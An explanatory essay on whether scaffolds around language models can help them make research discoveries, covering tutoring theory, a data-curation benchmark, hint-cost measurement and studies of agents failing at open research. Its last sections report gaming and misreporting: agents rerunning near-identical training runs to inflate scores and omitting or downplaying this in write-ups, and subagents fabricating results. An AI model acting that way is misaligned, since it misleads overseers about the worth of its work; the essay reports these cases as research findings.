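# Scaffolding for AI research: how far structure around a model can carry it toward discoveries it would not make alone

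## What a scaffold is, and what it means for a model to work unaided

A scaffold is everything around a language model that directs its work without changing the model itself: the program that calls it, the instructions and tools it gets, and the records that carry over from one step to the next. Many engineers call it a "harness". Scaffolds matter to research because a good one can supposedly help a model make advances it could not make alone. Judging that claim requires a careful definition of "alone".

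A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation it produces, and in ordinary use those weights stay fixed. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model produces more. Any text it uses for an answer must fit in its context window, the largest amount of text it can process at one time. It retains nothing between calls unless a program saves the text and puts it back into the window. On its own, the model can write a computer program but cannot run it.

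Software turns a model into an agent by calling it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a description of some tools, and the model writes a request, such as a command to run. The software runs it, adds the output to the context window and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or the software ends the run. In their survey of such systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. They split the harness into six parts: an interface for what the model observes, a manager for what enters the context window, the control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and state, and a layer that checks results and handles failures. An engineer can change any of these parts without changing the model.

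### Two borders

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, calls scaffolding a "fuzzy term" for code around a language model, typically excluding anything that changes the model's internals, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). This exclusion makes sense because a model with new weights is a different model, so a gain after training doesn't show what scaffolding could add to the original model.

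The boundary between model and scaffold moves, though. Guo and colleagues describe developers training into the weights the planning, tool use and error recovery that the harness used to supply. *AutoScaffold* (2026) is a borderline case. A teacher helps a student model during reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and revises the help as the student improves. The student is then tested without that help. On KernelBench, a benchmark of writing code for graphics processors, it still scored 3.0 points higher in correctness than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain counts as an effect of training because it remains when the scaffold is removed.

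A scaffold also differs from a person who supplies the discovery. If a mathematician tells a model which construction to try, and that construction is the discovery, the mathematician made it. A scaffold can still contain plenty of human knowledge, such as how to keep a log or when to give up on an approach. A rough test is whether someone could have written the instructions without knowing the answer. A reading list probably passes, even when one of the papers on it turns out to contain most of the solution.

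### The tutor and the wooden pyramid

It is unclear who first applied the word to language models, but AISafety.info points to an early use in a paper on PromptChainer, a visual tool for linking prompts together. The older use in psychology comes from Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, which studied a tutor who taught children aged three to five to build a wooden pyramid that was at first too hard for them. The paper described help that lets a child reach a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts". The adult takes over the parts of the task that exceed the child's capacity, and the child does the rest. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, stresses that the child was supposed to learn how to build the pyramid and need less help the next time, rather than just finish it.

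Wood and his co-authors listed six functions of a tutor. The left-hand column below follows their list, with some detail from Rogoff's paraphrase in *Apprenticeship in Thinking* (1990). The entries in the right-hand column match these functions only loosely.

| What the tutor does | Nearest counterpart in software |
|---|---|
| Recruits the child's interest in the task | Little is needed beyond a prompt that states the task |
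| Reduces the degrees of freedom, so that the child can manage the parts | A program that splits the task or limits the available actions |
| Keeps the child pursuing the goal | A control loop that repeats the goal, and a stored plan |
| Marks the critical features in which the child's attempt falls short | An evaluator: a test, experiment or judge that scores each attempt |
| Controls frustration | None for the emotion; rules for retrying, backing up or stopping |
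| Demonstrates an idealized solution | Worked examples and written descriptions of methods |

Demonstration is hard to apply to open research. Wood and his co-authors had in mind the usual tutoring situation, in which the tutor knows the answer, but in open research nobody does. A scaffold can then demonstrate only methods that worked on other problems, and it can mark where an attempt falls short only if there is a test that does not require knowing the answer.

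Good tutors also adjust how much they help. Stone describes a 1978 experiment by Wood and others with 32 three-year-olds, a block-tower puzzle and five levels of help, from slight to fully explicit. For one group of eight, the tutor moved up or down a level after each piece, depending on how the child had managed the last one. Help for the other three groups followed the child's progress less closely. The first group did best when the children later worked alone, but Stone calls the result ambiguous because nobody had measured what the children could do alone beforehand. The same omission would invalidate a claim about what scaffolding does for a language model. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) requires independent evidence that the learner cannot do the task unaided.

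Pea, a former doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory, traces the term "fading", the gradual withdrawal of support as the learner improves, to work by Collins, Brown and Newman in 1989. The review *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010) lists fading as one of three key characteristics of scaffolding, along with adjustment to the learner and the transfer of responsibility. If the support never fades, Pea would call the arrangement "distributed intelligence" rather than scaffolding, meaning an ability that people and their tools have jointly.

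By Pea's standard, most scaffolds for language models are misnamed. The model's weights do not change during a run, so it learns nothing lasting from the help, and without the harness the next call starts where the first one did. Pea would not have counted this against them, since he remarks that nobody expects fading to be part of how people use stairs or aeroplanes. The claim about research is therefore about what M and H can do together, whether or not M ever manages without H.

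### Unaided and unguided

"Alone" can mean two things. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an example that helps distinguish them. The task is to pick 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 so that a model that answers questions about images scores as high as possible after training on them.

Suppose someone gives this problem to a language model as a single prompt, and the model only writes back some advice, perhaps to balance the sources and drop very short replies. The model is then working unaided. It has not seen the data, and nothing has tested its advice.

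In the next version, an agent gets the question along with a terminal, the data, and a command that trains the image model and returns its scores. The agent can look at examples, write a selection script, see how the result does and try again. It has a great deal of help, but it works unguided, because the setup includes no instructions on how to search. In the last version, the same agent has the same tools and also a procedure to follow. In every round, it has to choose a published method, explain why it suits the problem, adapt it to the data and test it.

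If the second version beats the first, that would show that tools and feedback are useful, which hardly anyone disputes. Whether the third beats the second is a harder question, and Kang and colleagues ran those two versions.

Kang and colleagues also propose that researchers report how strong a scaffold was, using a ladder with five rungs. On the lowest rung, an open instruction states the goal and the rules. A broad prompt adds general directions in which to look. A skill list names particular methods, and an executable skill card lays one out in steps that the agent can turn into code. On the highest rung, the scripted pipeline, people have fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Tasks low on the ladder test whether the agent can discover a method, while tasks high on it test whether the agent can carry out a method and adapt it. Kang and colleagues consider both worth measuring. But a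 score from the top of the ladder is poor evidence about discovery, so readers can't tell which ability a score reflects unless the paper also reports the rung.

### The data curation study

Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, holds everything fixed except the data. The agent submits a selection, the harness checks it for overlap with the test questions, and then a fixed recipe trains the image model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and scores it on eight benchmarks. A session has ten such rounds, and the best round is its result.

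The image model averaged 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Ten random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the best scored 32.5. Two published selection methods, ICONS and ARDS, reached 33.3 and 33.2. With the open prompt, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, which is 59% of the gain from the full pool with about 1.5% of the examples. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, averaged 33.3. Fewer than ten of the agents' more than 500 rounds crashed.

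The agents were narrow researchers. In one Claude Code session, every round after the second changed only how many examples to take from each source. In their notes, the agents gave reasons such as "increase diversity" but named no evidence that could support or contradict them.

Kang and colleagues then tried four scaffolds on Claude Code. Two were light, meaning the agent could ignore them: a list of strategy families and a set of cards summarizing research papers. The other two were binding. "Self-research" required the agent to write down an observation, a hypothesis and an expected effect before each change. "Adapt papers" required it to base each round on a specific card, try the other three categories of method before repeating one, and avoid a list of low-effort moves. In the table, a "shallow" round is a local adjustment with a weak rationale. A language model assigned these labels,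 so the percentages are rough.

| Condition | Mean score | Best score | Rounds with a new family of method | Shallow rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| Strategy list (light) | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Paper cards (light) | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Self-research (heavy) | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Adapt papers (heavy) | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

The light scaffolds changed the agent's plans more than its code. It would mention clustering or training dynamics, then adjust the source quotas again. So it knew of these methods but rarely made the effort to implement them. With self-research, the agent cited concrete evidence in 91% of rounds, up from 57%, but this did not lead it to new approaches, and it finished lower than it had with no guidance.

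The best "adapt papers" session shows how the binding rules helped. The first five methods the agent adapted all scored below that session's random selection. For the sixth, it borrowed from EL2N, a published technique that finds important examples early in training. The agent ran the untuned image model over 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 with the highest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted them. This raised the score to 33.7. The agent wrote in its log that the very hardest examples probably included corrupt ones, and in the ninth round it filtered out those whose replies had extreme losses. That selection scored 34.9, above what ICONS and ARDS achieved with 100,000 examples (34.5 and 34.1). After five failures in a row, an agent free to choose would have had good reason to return to source ratios. Only 20% of rounds in this condition improved the score, against 30% with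 the open prompt, so anyone who judged the search by its steady progress would have preferred the open prompt, even though it did worse.

The means for the open prompt and "adapt papers" differ by only 0.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.8, so the evidence that "adapt papers" does better rests largely on one session's peak. In a rerun with Codex, "adapt papers" again beat the open prompt, 34.3 to 33.5, while self-research scored 33.0. But Claude Code with a different model, Sonnet 4.6, reached 34.2 on the open prompt alone. When Kang and colleagues extended sessions to as many as 50 rounds, average scores kept rising even without guidance. The heavy scaffold had found its best selection within the first ten rounds, so part of its benefit may be speed. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which ingredient of the heavy scaffolds was responsible for the gains, since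 each scaffold combines several.

The remaining distinction is between scaffolding and help from people. EL2N came from a human paper, and in its log the agent credited the idea of removing noisy high-loss examples to another, *Dataset Cartography*. Claude Code had compiled the cards from such papers before the sessions began. But no person told the agent to use either method or to combine them, and whoever wrote the rules did not need to know that the combination would work. By the rough test above, this was scaffolding. With it, the agent adapted known methods, which is a much smaller achievement than finding a new one.

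## The trellis analogy and the argument behind it

Without support, a climbing plant sprawls along the ground. A trellis directs that same growth upward. In the analogy, a scaffold directs an AI model's abilities in a similar way, so the model can make discoveries it would not make alone, even though the scaffold has no intelligence of its own.

Addy Osmani's *Scaffolding*, a short explainer for programmers, applies the analogy to coding agents. His trellis is everything a team puts in place before the agent starts writing code: project templates, type definitions, tests and a file of instructions. Much of it gives the agent feedback. If the agent breaks a type rule, the compiler catches the mistake immediately, and if it breaks a working feature, a test fails. Osmani argues that the more of this structure a team provides, the less the agent has to invent, and "invention is where agents make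 the most mistakes".

That recommendation is awkward for research, because a discovery is more or less an invention. A scaffold that works by sparing the agent the need to invent won't produce one, so a research scaffold would have to get the agent to invent in better places.

The analogy also assumes a gardener who knows where the plant should end up and builds the trellis to reach it. A programmer usually knows what the finished code should do, but in open research nobody knows the answer, so people can at most build the scaffold one step at a time, with some test to show whether the last step made progress.

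### Patel's question

The case for trying this in research grew partly out of a question that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel kept asking in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes him asking Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorized nearly everything people have written hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, recalled quipping in 2023 that they probably had, and "we just haven't asked them", but by February 2025 he was less sure. AI systems have made discoveries since then, so the premise of Patel's question no longer holds, but the explanations people offered at the time still matter.

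In April 2025, Patel raised it again in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* with the blogger Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project. Patel's example was a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a way that resembles a migraine, and concluded that magnesium supplements might help. Both facts were available to anyone who read enough. A model has read far more than any researcher, so it should find such pairs all the time.

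Alexander answered that people can't do this either. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly any of them notice that all four come from an old root meaning something like luck until an etymology dictionary points it out, even though the connection is easy to check. Patel objected that some people do find such connections. David Anthony, who wrote *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*, saw that languages across India and Europe share words for wheels and carts, which have existed for only about 6,000 years, and inferred that all those languages must have come from one group of people. Genetic evidence for such a group came about a decade later. Alexander replied that Anthony had presumably thought about the subject for years, and that discovery comes from applying good heuristics (rules of thumb about what is worth trying) until one happens to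 work.

He then imagined a scaffold for the job. An agent would compare every combination of words it knows and write down on a scratch pad any that sound very similar. If many words of the same type turned up, the agent would stop and think about why. Alexander didn't believe anyone had tried this, and he expected it to fail at first because there are too many combinations. 100,000 words make about 5 billion pairs, and 100,000 facts taken three at a time make about 167 trillion triples. Chess engines have the same problem and handle it with heuristics for which moves deserve a closer look. The essayist Gwern, responding to the same question, was more willing to spend computing power on the search. He proposed systems that devote most of their computing power to a "wasteful" background search for connections, with the finds serving as training data for cheaper models.

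Kokotajlo suggested three remedies. The first was scaffolding, which he thought nobody had seriously tried for this purpose, though Patel believed Google DeepMind had. The second was larger models, but developers had already made models somewhat bigger without getting such discoveries. The third, which he considered the most important, was training. A model that learns to predict existing text gets little reward for connecting distant facts, so he wasn't surprised that models were bad at it. The software blogger Sean Goedecke also gave, as one possible explanation, the lack of a good "idea scaffolding", a product that would do for new ideas what coding agents do for code.

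Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, was more confident. In May 2025 he told Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that models' supposed inability to do new science seemed like a "skill issue" (gamers' slang for a player's own failing) on the part of the people who set them up. His main example was a drug that the research organization FutureHouse had found with a system that read the medical literature and proposed laboratory experiments. Stuff reported, however, that human scientists overrode several of those proposals and that the system's analysis agent relied heavily on prompts that people supplied. Bricken also mentioned a long prompt that made a model very good at guessing where a photograph was taken, though he hadn't compared it with a plain prompt. The long prompt had the model consider five hypotheses and assign a probability to each.

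Patel described these as ways of constraining a model's output to get "the good part of the distribution". This describes more exactly what a trellis might do. A model can produce an enormous range of texts, most of them very improbable, and a good scaffold makes some of the valuable but improbable ones likely.

### The premises

Nobody in either interview sets the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

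1. The model already holds the knowledge and skills that a discovery needs.
2. It fails to make the discovery because it lacks direction.
3. Structure can supply direction without supplying the answer.

Therefore, with the right structure, the model will make discoveries that it would not make alone.

The opening premise is weakest in its claim about "skills". Models know a great deal, but Alexander's scaffold stalls because the model lacks a sense of which connections are worth pursuing, and that sense may be most of what it takes to be a good researcher. If an engineer writes heuristics into the scaffold to make up for this, the scaffold contributes ability as well as direction. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines one common type of search scaffold as a hand-engineered framework that compensates for the model's "limited intrinsic capacity for discovery". Human experts typically design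 its rules for selecting and storing candidate solutions. Such a scaffold seems more like a prosthesis than a trellis, because it makes up for an ability the model lacks. Some discoveries also depend on facts that nobody has written down yet, as in Bricken's drug example, where people had to run the experiments.

Kokotajlo's other two remedies, a larger model and different training, suggest explanations that compete with a lack of direction. If a larger or differently trained model makes the discovery under the same instructions, the old model didn't fail for lack of direction. The premise is also hard to test as long as "direction" can mean almost anything. Unguided agents tend to return to small variations on whatever worked last, which looks like a lack of direction. But when Kang and colleagues made the agent state a hypothesis and evidence before every change, its scores fell. A defender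 of the premise could still say that this was the wrong sort of direction.

It may be hard to provide useful structure without also providing part of the answer. Instructions that suit any problem, such as "consider several hypotheses", may be too general to help with a hard one. More specific instructions could help, but they may reflect what their author already knows about the solution. The "adapt papers" rules from the same study fall between these extremes. They fixed the steps of each round but let the agent decide which weakness to address and how.

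Even if all three premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. Suppose a scaffold raises the chance of a particular discovery from one in a trillion to one in a million per attempt. It has given the model a great deal of direction, but making the discovery would still take about a million attempts and a way to tell which of them succeeded.

### One hint at a time

Suppose only the person who writes a model's prompts knows that magnesium affects migraine. She first asks the model for a new treatment based on the published literature, and gets nothing useful. She then tells it to look for two conditions with similar effects on the body. Next she says that one of them is a dietary deficiency, then that the other is migraine, then that the missing mineral is magnesium. Now the model only has to write down the answer. The discovery would have been the model's if it had found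 the treatment after the first request, but it clearly isn't after the last hint. At which hint did it stop being the model's?

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) describes an experiment similar to this one that measures each hint in bits. The model under test, called the "generator", tries to arrive at the main idea of a recent paper it has not seen. It writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, the "guide", is given a summary of the paper and only picks answers. If the generator gave the chosen answer probability *p*, the hint counts as −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 counts as about 10. A third model judges whether the final idea matches the paper's.

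Suppose the hints on a successful path total *K* bits. If the generator runs again without the guide and chooses among its own answers at random, using the probabilities it assigned, it will follow the same path with probability 2^(−*K*), because adding the bits is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Other paths may also lead to the idea, so the generator's chance of getting there without hints is at least 2^(−*K*).

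One of the papers, SkillNet, describes a shared library of skills for AI agents. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached its central idea as follows.

| Cost of hints so far (bits) | What the model had arrived at | Bits still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9 | The field: memory and knowledge for language agents | 52.2 |
| 32.8 | A library of reusable skills | 31.3 |
| 48.2 | A shared hub, with a language model vetting contributions | 15.9 |
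| 62.0 | A "skill ontology" that organizes the skills and their relations | 2.1 |
| 64.1 | A full proposal that the judge accepted | 0 |

As a rough test, an instruction counts as scaffolding rather than human help if someone could have written it without knowing the answer. This test works for some of these hints. A supervisor who had never heard of SkillNet could easily tell a student to work on memory for language agents, and might suggest a skill library. But anyone who could supply "skill ontology" at the right moment already had the idea. The discovery stops being the model's somewhere between those hints, though I can't see that any single hint marks the point where it does.

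In the third row, the proposal satisfied a more lenient judge, which required only a concrete idea with the same research direction and type of contribution. Getting the direction right had therefore taken three quarters of the hints. Across 74 papers, Anthropic's Opus 5 needed an average of 72.2 bits for the whole idea and 56.8 for its direction. The broad field and the type of contribution took only about 15 bits, while specific concepts it was missing took 44. In a fifth of the questions about these concepts, none of the phrases it offered was right, and the guide had to confirm the first two letters, as in a crossword. So a direction precise enough to lead to a particular idea already contains much of that idea.

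Fable 5.1, the best single model, needed a median of 69.9 bits of guidance across 87 papers, which guarantees only about a one in 10²¹ chance of finding a given idea without hints. Wen and colleagues caution that this doesn't show models can't have good ideas, because the figure concerns one particular idea and countless others might be as good. A better guide might also get the model to the same idea with fewer bits.

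This measure doesn't count help that is the same for every paper, such as the map of 3,035 research topics and the set of questioning strategies that all the generators received. It can therefore test the premise that structure can leave the answer out. A good scaffold should reduce the bits of help needed to reach an idea without containing anything specific to that idea. Some changes did reduce the number. When Wen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submit eight candidate ideas at a time instead of one, the median for the right direction fell from 63.7 to 53.1 bits, though the figure for the full idea hardly changed. A different way of condensing the model's earlier work reduced the figure for the full idea from 74.9 to 68.1 bits. Training made a bigger difference than either change. GLM 5.3 has the same base model as GLM 5.2 but different later training, and it needed 53.4 bits for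 the direction, compared with 100.6 for GLM 5.2.

Real research has no guide who has read the paper, but an experiment can sometimes take the guide's place. The trellis then greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Finding a 64-bit idea in one leap would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or 18 quintillion. If the same idea consists of 16 choices with 16 options each, and a test can confirm each choice before the next, 256 attempts are enough. Sholto Douglas, Bricken's colleague, similarly told Patel that in his experience models did well when someone could give them a good feedback loop and struggled otherwise. Working step by step requires that each part of the idea be testable before the rest exists. It is hard to see what experiment would have pointed to a skill ontology before anyone had built the library.

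### Whether structure narrows ideas

A trellis might also make every plant grow the same way. According to *Implicit scaffolding in interactive simulations* (2013), some researchers have a similar concern about education, fearing that too much explicit direction reduces students' agency. A model under tight instructions might likewise produce ideas that are sound but similar to each other.

Mooney, Kim and colleagues report the opposite in *Structure Liberates* (2026). Their system, SciSense, writes research plans in eight stages, such as gathering sources, building a framework and forming a hypothesis. To create examples, they had a large language model write 120,000 plans from the lists of works that real papers cite. For half of these, called Hindsight, the model also received a summary of the real paper and reconstructed a route from the cited works to it. For the other half, called Foresight,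 it received only summaries of the cited works and proposed something new. They then trained eight smaller models on the plans, giving them the works each real paper cited but never the paper itself.

Mooney and colleagues had each model write five plans for each of 100 new lists of cited works and measured how similar the five were. The Hindsight models produced the most varied plans on all four measures, in all eight cases, even though the Foresight models' examples could go in any direction. A language model acting as judge also rated the Hindsight plans 2.0% higher in quality. When a coding agent turned plans into software and a short paper, the Hindsight plans again led to the best results, but that test used only five lists of cited works.

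The title claims more than the comparison supports. Hindsight and Foresight plans both follow the eight stages, so that structure can't explain the difference between them. The model that wrote the examples knew the end result for Hindsight but not for Foresight. Mooney and colleagues say the difference arises because each Hindsight example leads to a different real paper, while all the Foresight examples reflect a single model's habits. If so, the variety came from the human researchers who wrote those papers.

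The study also changed the models' weights, so it is mainly a study of training. Only the coding agent received the plans as a scaffold, and the judge scored its work on whether it ran, how well it drew on earlier research and how useful it was, not on the range of its ideas. The data curation experiment is more direct evidence because the model stayed the same. The "adapt papers" rules broadened the agent's search, though part of that effect was automatic because the rules limited how soon the agent could return to a category of method.

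## Why models left to direct their own research fail

The argument for scaffolding assumes that models fail at research because they lack direction. That explains some failures, but models can also fail when people tell them what to do or even give them the answer. They can do some kinds of research well, and have recently solved famous open problems in mathematics. They seem to do worst when they have to decide for themselves what to try, how much a result proves and when to stop.

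### Two tests of whole projects

The research group Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval to see whether an agent could find an advance as good as one that people had just made. Owen and Bye (2026) report the early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The human advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, and Epoch compared the new technique's gain with SDPO's.

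On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. Owen's full report (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

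Epoch's agents had a number to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without one. They gave it the main question from each of two unpublished papers by different research groups, and had researchers who wrote the papers grade what it produced. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a tabular model's input data have shifted away from the data it was fitted to. The agent was Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, rented graphics processors, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model.

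| Measure | Personas | Table data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from the human author (1 to 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Originality (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the model budget used | just over a third | about 40% |
| References in the agent's paper and the human one | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |

The two agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found the fault and fixed it. They also turned up a few minor findings that interested the human authors, but neither made much progress on its research question.

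The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the verdicts, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected unread.

The agents in this study had some guidance. They were told how long to explore, when to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be, and were encouraged to spend the whole budget. This makes the study more useful here, because a lack of direction is a less convincing explanation when an agent fails at something its instructions covered.

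### Errors that multiply

If a project takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins everything, the project succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. An agent has even odds of completing ln(1/2)/ln *p* steps, which is about 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. So an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a project about ten times as long with the same odds of success.

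Some steps in real research are harder for models than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the differences. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics divided research projects they cared about into typical kinds of work and assembled 1,125 questions with known answers. The best scores by field ranged from 0.60 in chemistry and physics to 0.75 in materials. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a conventional science quiz. On the new questions, it scored 0.85 at planning how to make a molecule but only 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. A project that needed one step of each kind would succeed about 20% of the time, and perfecting the planning would raise that only to 23%.

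The study dates from December 2025 and its models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability. It still matters for the formula because it shows that a model that can try again doesn't need every step to succeed. Song and colleagues also put models in a loop where they proposed hypotheses, got results back from simulations or experiments, and revised. Some models did well on whole projects despite low scores on the kinds of question those projects involved.

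The formula is harsh because it assumes that nobody repairs errors. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, subagents made up or misrepresented a result five times. The main agent had been told to double-check the work it delegated to them, and it caught all five. Checking each step is worthwhile because errors that the agent catches and fixes drop out of the calculation.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a table, a task that requires no planning. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context already contained earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering, as all the leading models of 2026 do, largely avoided it.

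In the runs with one of those newer models, a bug in OpenClaw crashed the agent's session 14 times on the table-data question and five times on the personas question. Each time, the harness restarted the agent with an empty context window and a pointer to its files. If a window full of old mistakes had been the main problem, the table-data run should have gone better, but it scored lower. This comparison can't settle the matter, because it covers only two runs on different questions and the files may have carried earlier mistakes forward.

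In those two runs, the agents tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when they found no effect. If a test detects a real effect only half the time, an agent relying on it will discard half its good ideas, and unlike a program crash, this error gives no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### The same few ideas

Models also tend to come up with familiar ideas. *Magellan* (Chang, 2025) calls regions of familiar ideas "gravity wells" and tests several ways to escape them with a very small model. Research ideas from a plain agent loop averaged 4.6 out of 10, against 7.9 for a single prompt, because the agent strayed from the theme. A language model did the scoring, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about current ones.

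The problem is easier to see when many agents work in parallel. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study of "weak-to-strong supervision", which means getting good performance from a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise its training. According to the summary *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, the agents tended to converge on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own answers. The remedy was to give each of nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction, such as combining weak-to-strong training with a method that uses no labels. The agents then explored eleven families of methods. Because none of the directions contained a solution, this is one of the clearest cases of missing direction in the evidence.

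Using models from different companies may not add much variety. Song and colleagues compared four leading models, each from a different company, and found that they tended to be strong and weak on the same kinds of question, with correlations above 0.8 for every pair in chemistry and physics. On four of 22 questions about making a class of porous crystals, all four models made the same mistake, so a majority vote would have confirmed it. They suspect that similar training data are the cause. The study measured answers rather than ideas, but a scaffold that relies on several models to criticize each other would have the same problem.

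Prime Intellect, an AI company, had wondered whether its agents lacked new ideas because they paid too much attention to other people's code contributions. In August 2026 it ran newer models on a research task without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. So the tendency toward known methods is at least partly in the weights, and not only a result of looking things up.

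*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of where the capacity for new ideas comes from. It builds on an old statistical rule, which can be illustrated with a birdwatcher's notebook. The share of her sightings that are of species she has seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next bird will be of a species new to her. For a language model, the equivalent of a species seen once is a "monofact", a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data. A model trained on data with many monofacts should, if it is well calibrated, give more probability to statements it has never encountered, some of which will be discoveries and others false.

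Uzunoglu and colleagues suppose that each plausible new statement has a probability between α and β of being true, given what is in the training data. The ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the plausible new statements that the model produces must then lie between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If every candidate has an even chance, the model can expect one falsehood per discovery. If every candidate has one chance in a hundred, it can expect 99. They also derive a ceiling on the probability that the model gives to discoveries:

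β × (monofact rate + calibration error + a term that shrinks as the training set grows)

In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more monofacts made more discoveries. A discovery here was a real answer that the model produced and that researchers had published after its training data ended.

The ceiling applies to a single attempt, so a search with many attempts and a good test could still succeed. But according to the theory, bolder ideas are less likely to be true and bring more falsehoods per discovery. A scaffold that prompts the model for bolder ideas therefore also needs a way to tell the true ones from the false ones.

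### Small steps and early stops

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* is a loop in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps whatever changes lower the error. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes him as saying that the results weren't ground-breaking research yet, "but all the adjustments are 'real'". The agent tuned the constants of a standard algorithm and added a multiplier in one place. Some of its improvements came from luck rather than research, because it had changed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Karpathy found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

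Small steps make sense when the score rewards them. In the data curation study, the open prompt produced steadier progress than the binding "adapt papers" rules but a lower final score. It is harder to explain why agents stop exploring when nothing rewards them for stopping.

The personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, forgot about the other two and finished exploring after five hours. The table-data agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and rejected all of them. Although it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it never changed its approach again and instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the two agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the draft again.

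Kirgis and colleagues think the agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. The agents learned from human writing, in which a week is a short time to spend on a paper, but an agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

The same behaviour appears in a much simpler setting. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) had agents learn a judge's hidden preferences from a limited number of scores. Models improved as they got more scores, but by default they did not use everything available to them. Fable 5 beat every other model when scores were scarce, but it failed to improve at the largest budget and ended up around the level of Opus 4.6, an older model.

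A program can quite easily keep an agent from stopping early, but in one test this didn't fix the other problems with its research. Kirgis and colleagues reran the table-data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, inside a loop that restarted the agent whenever time and money remained and gave it a fresh review of its draft. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money switching between hypotheses, and by the time it began to test one at scale, only a few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. It did find a dataset with a naturally occurring shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small to support firm conclusions, and it made no novel contribution.

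### Results that look better than they are

In Epoch's test, both agents struggled to improve their scores, so they reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the variation between them. Reruns can raise the best score even if the method is useless. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Both agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

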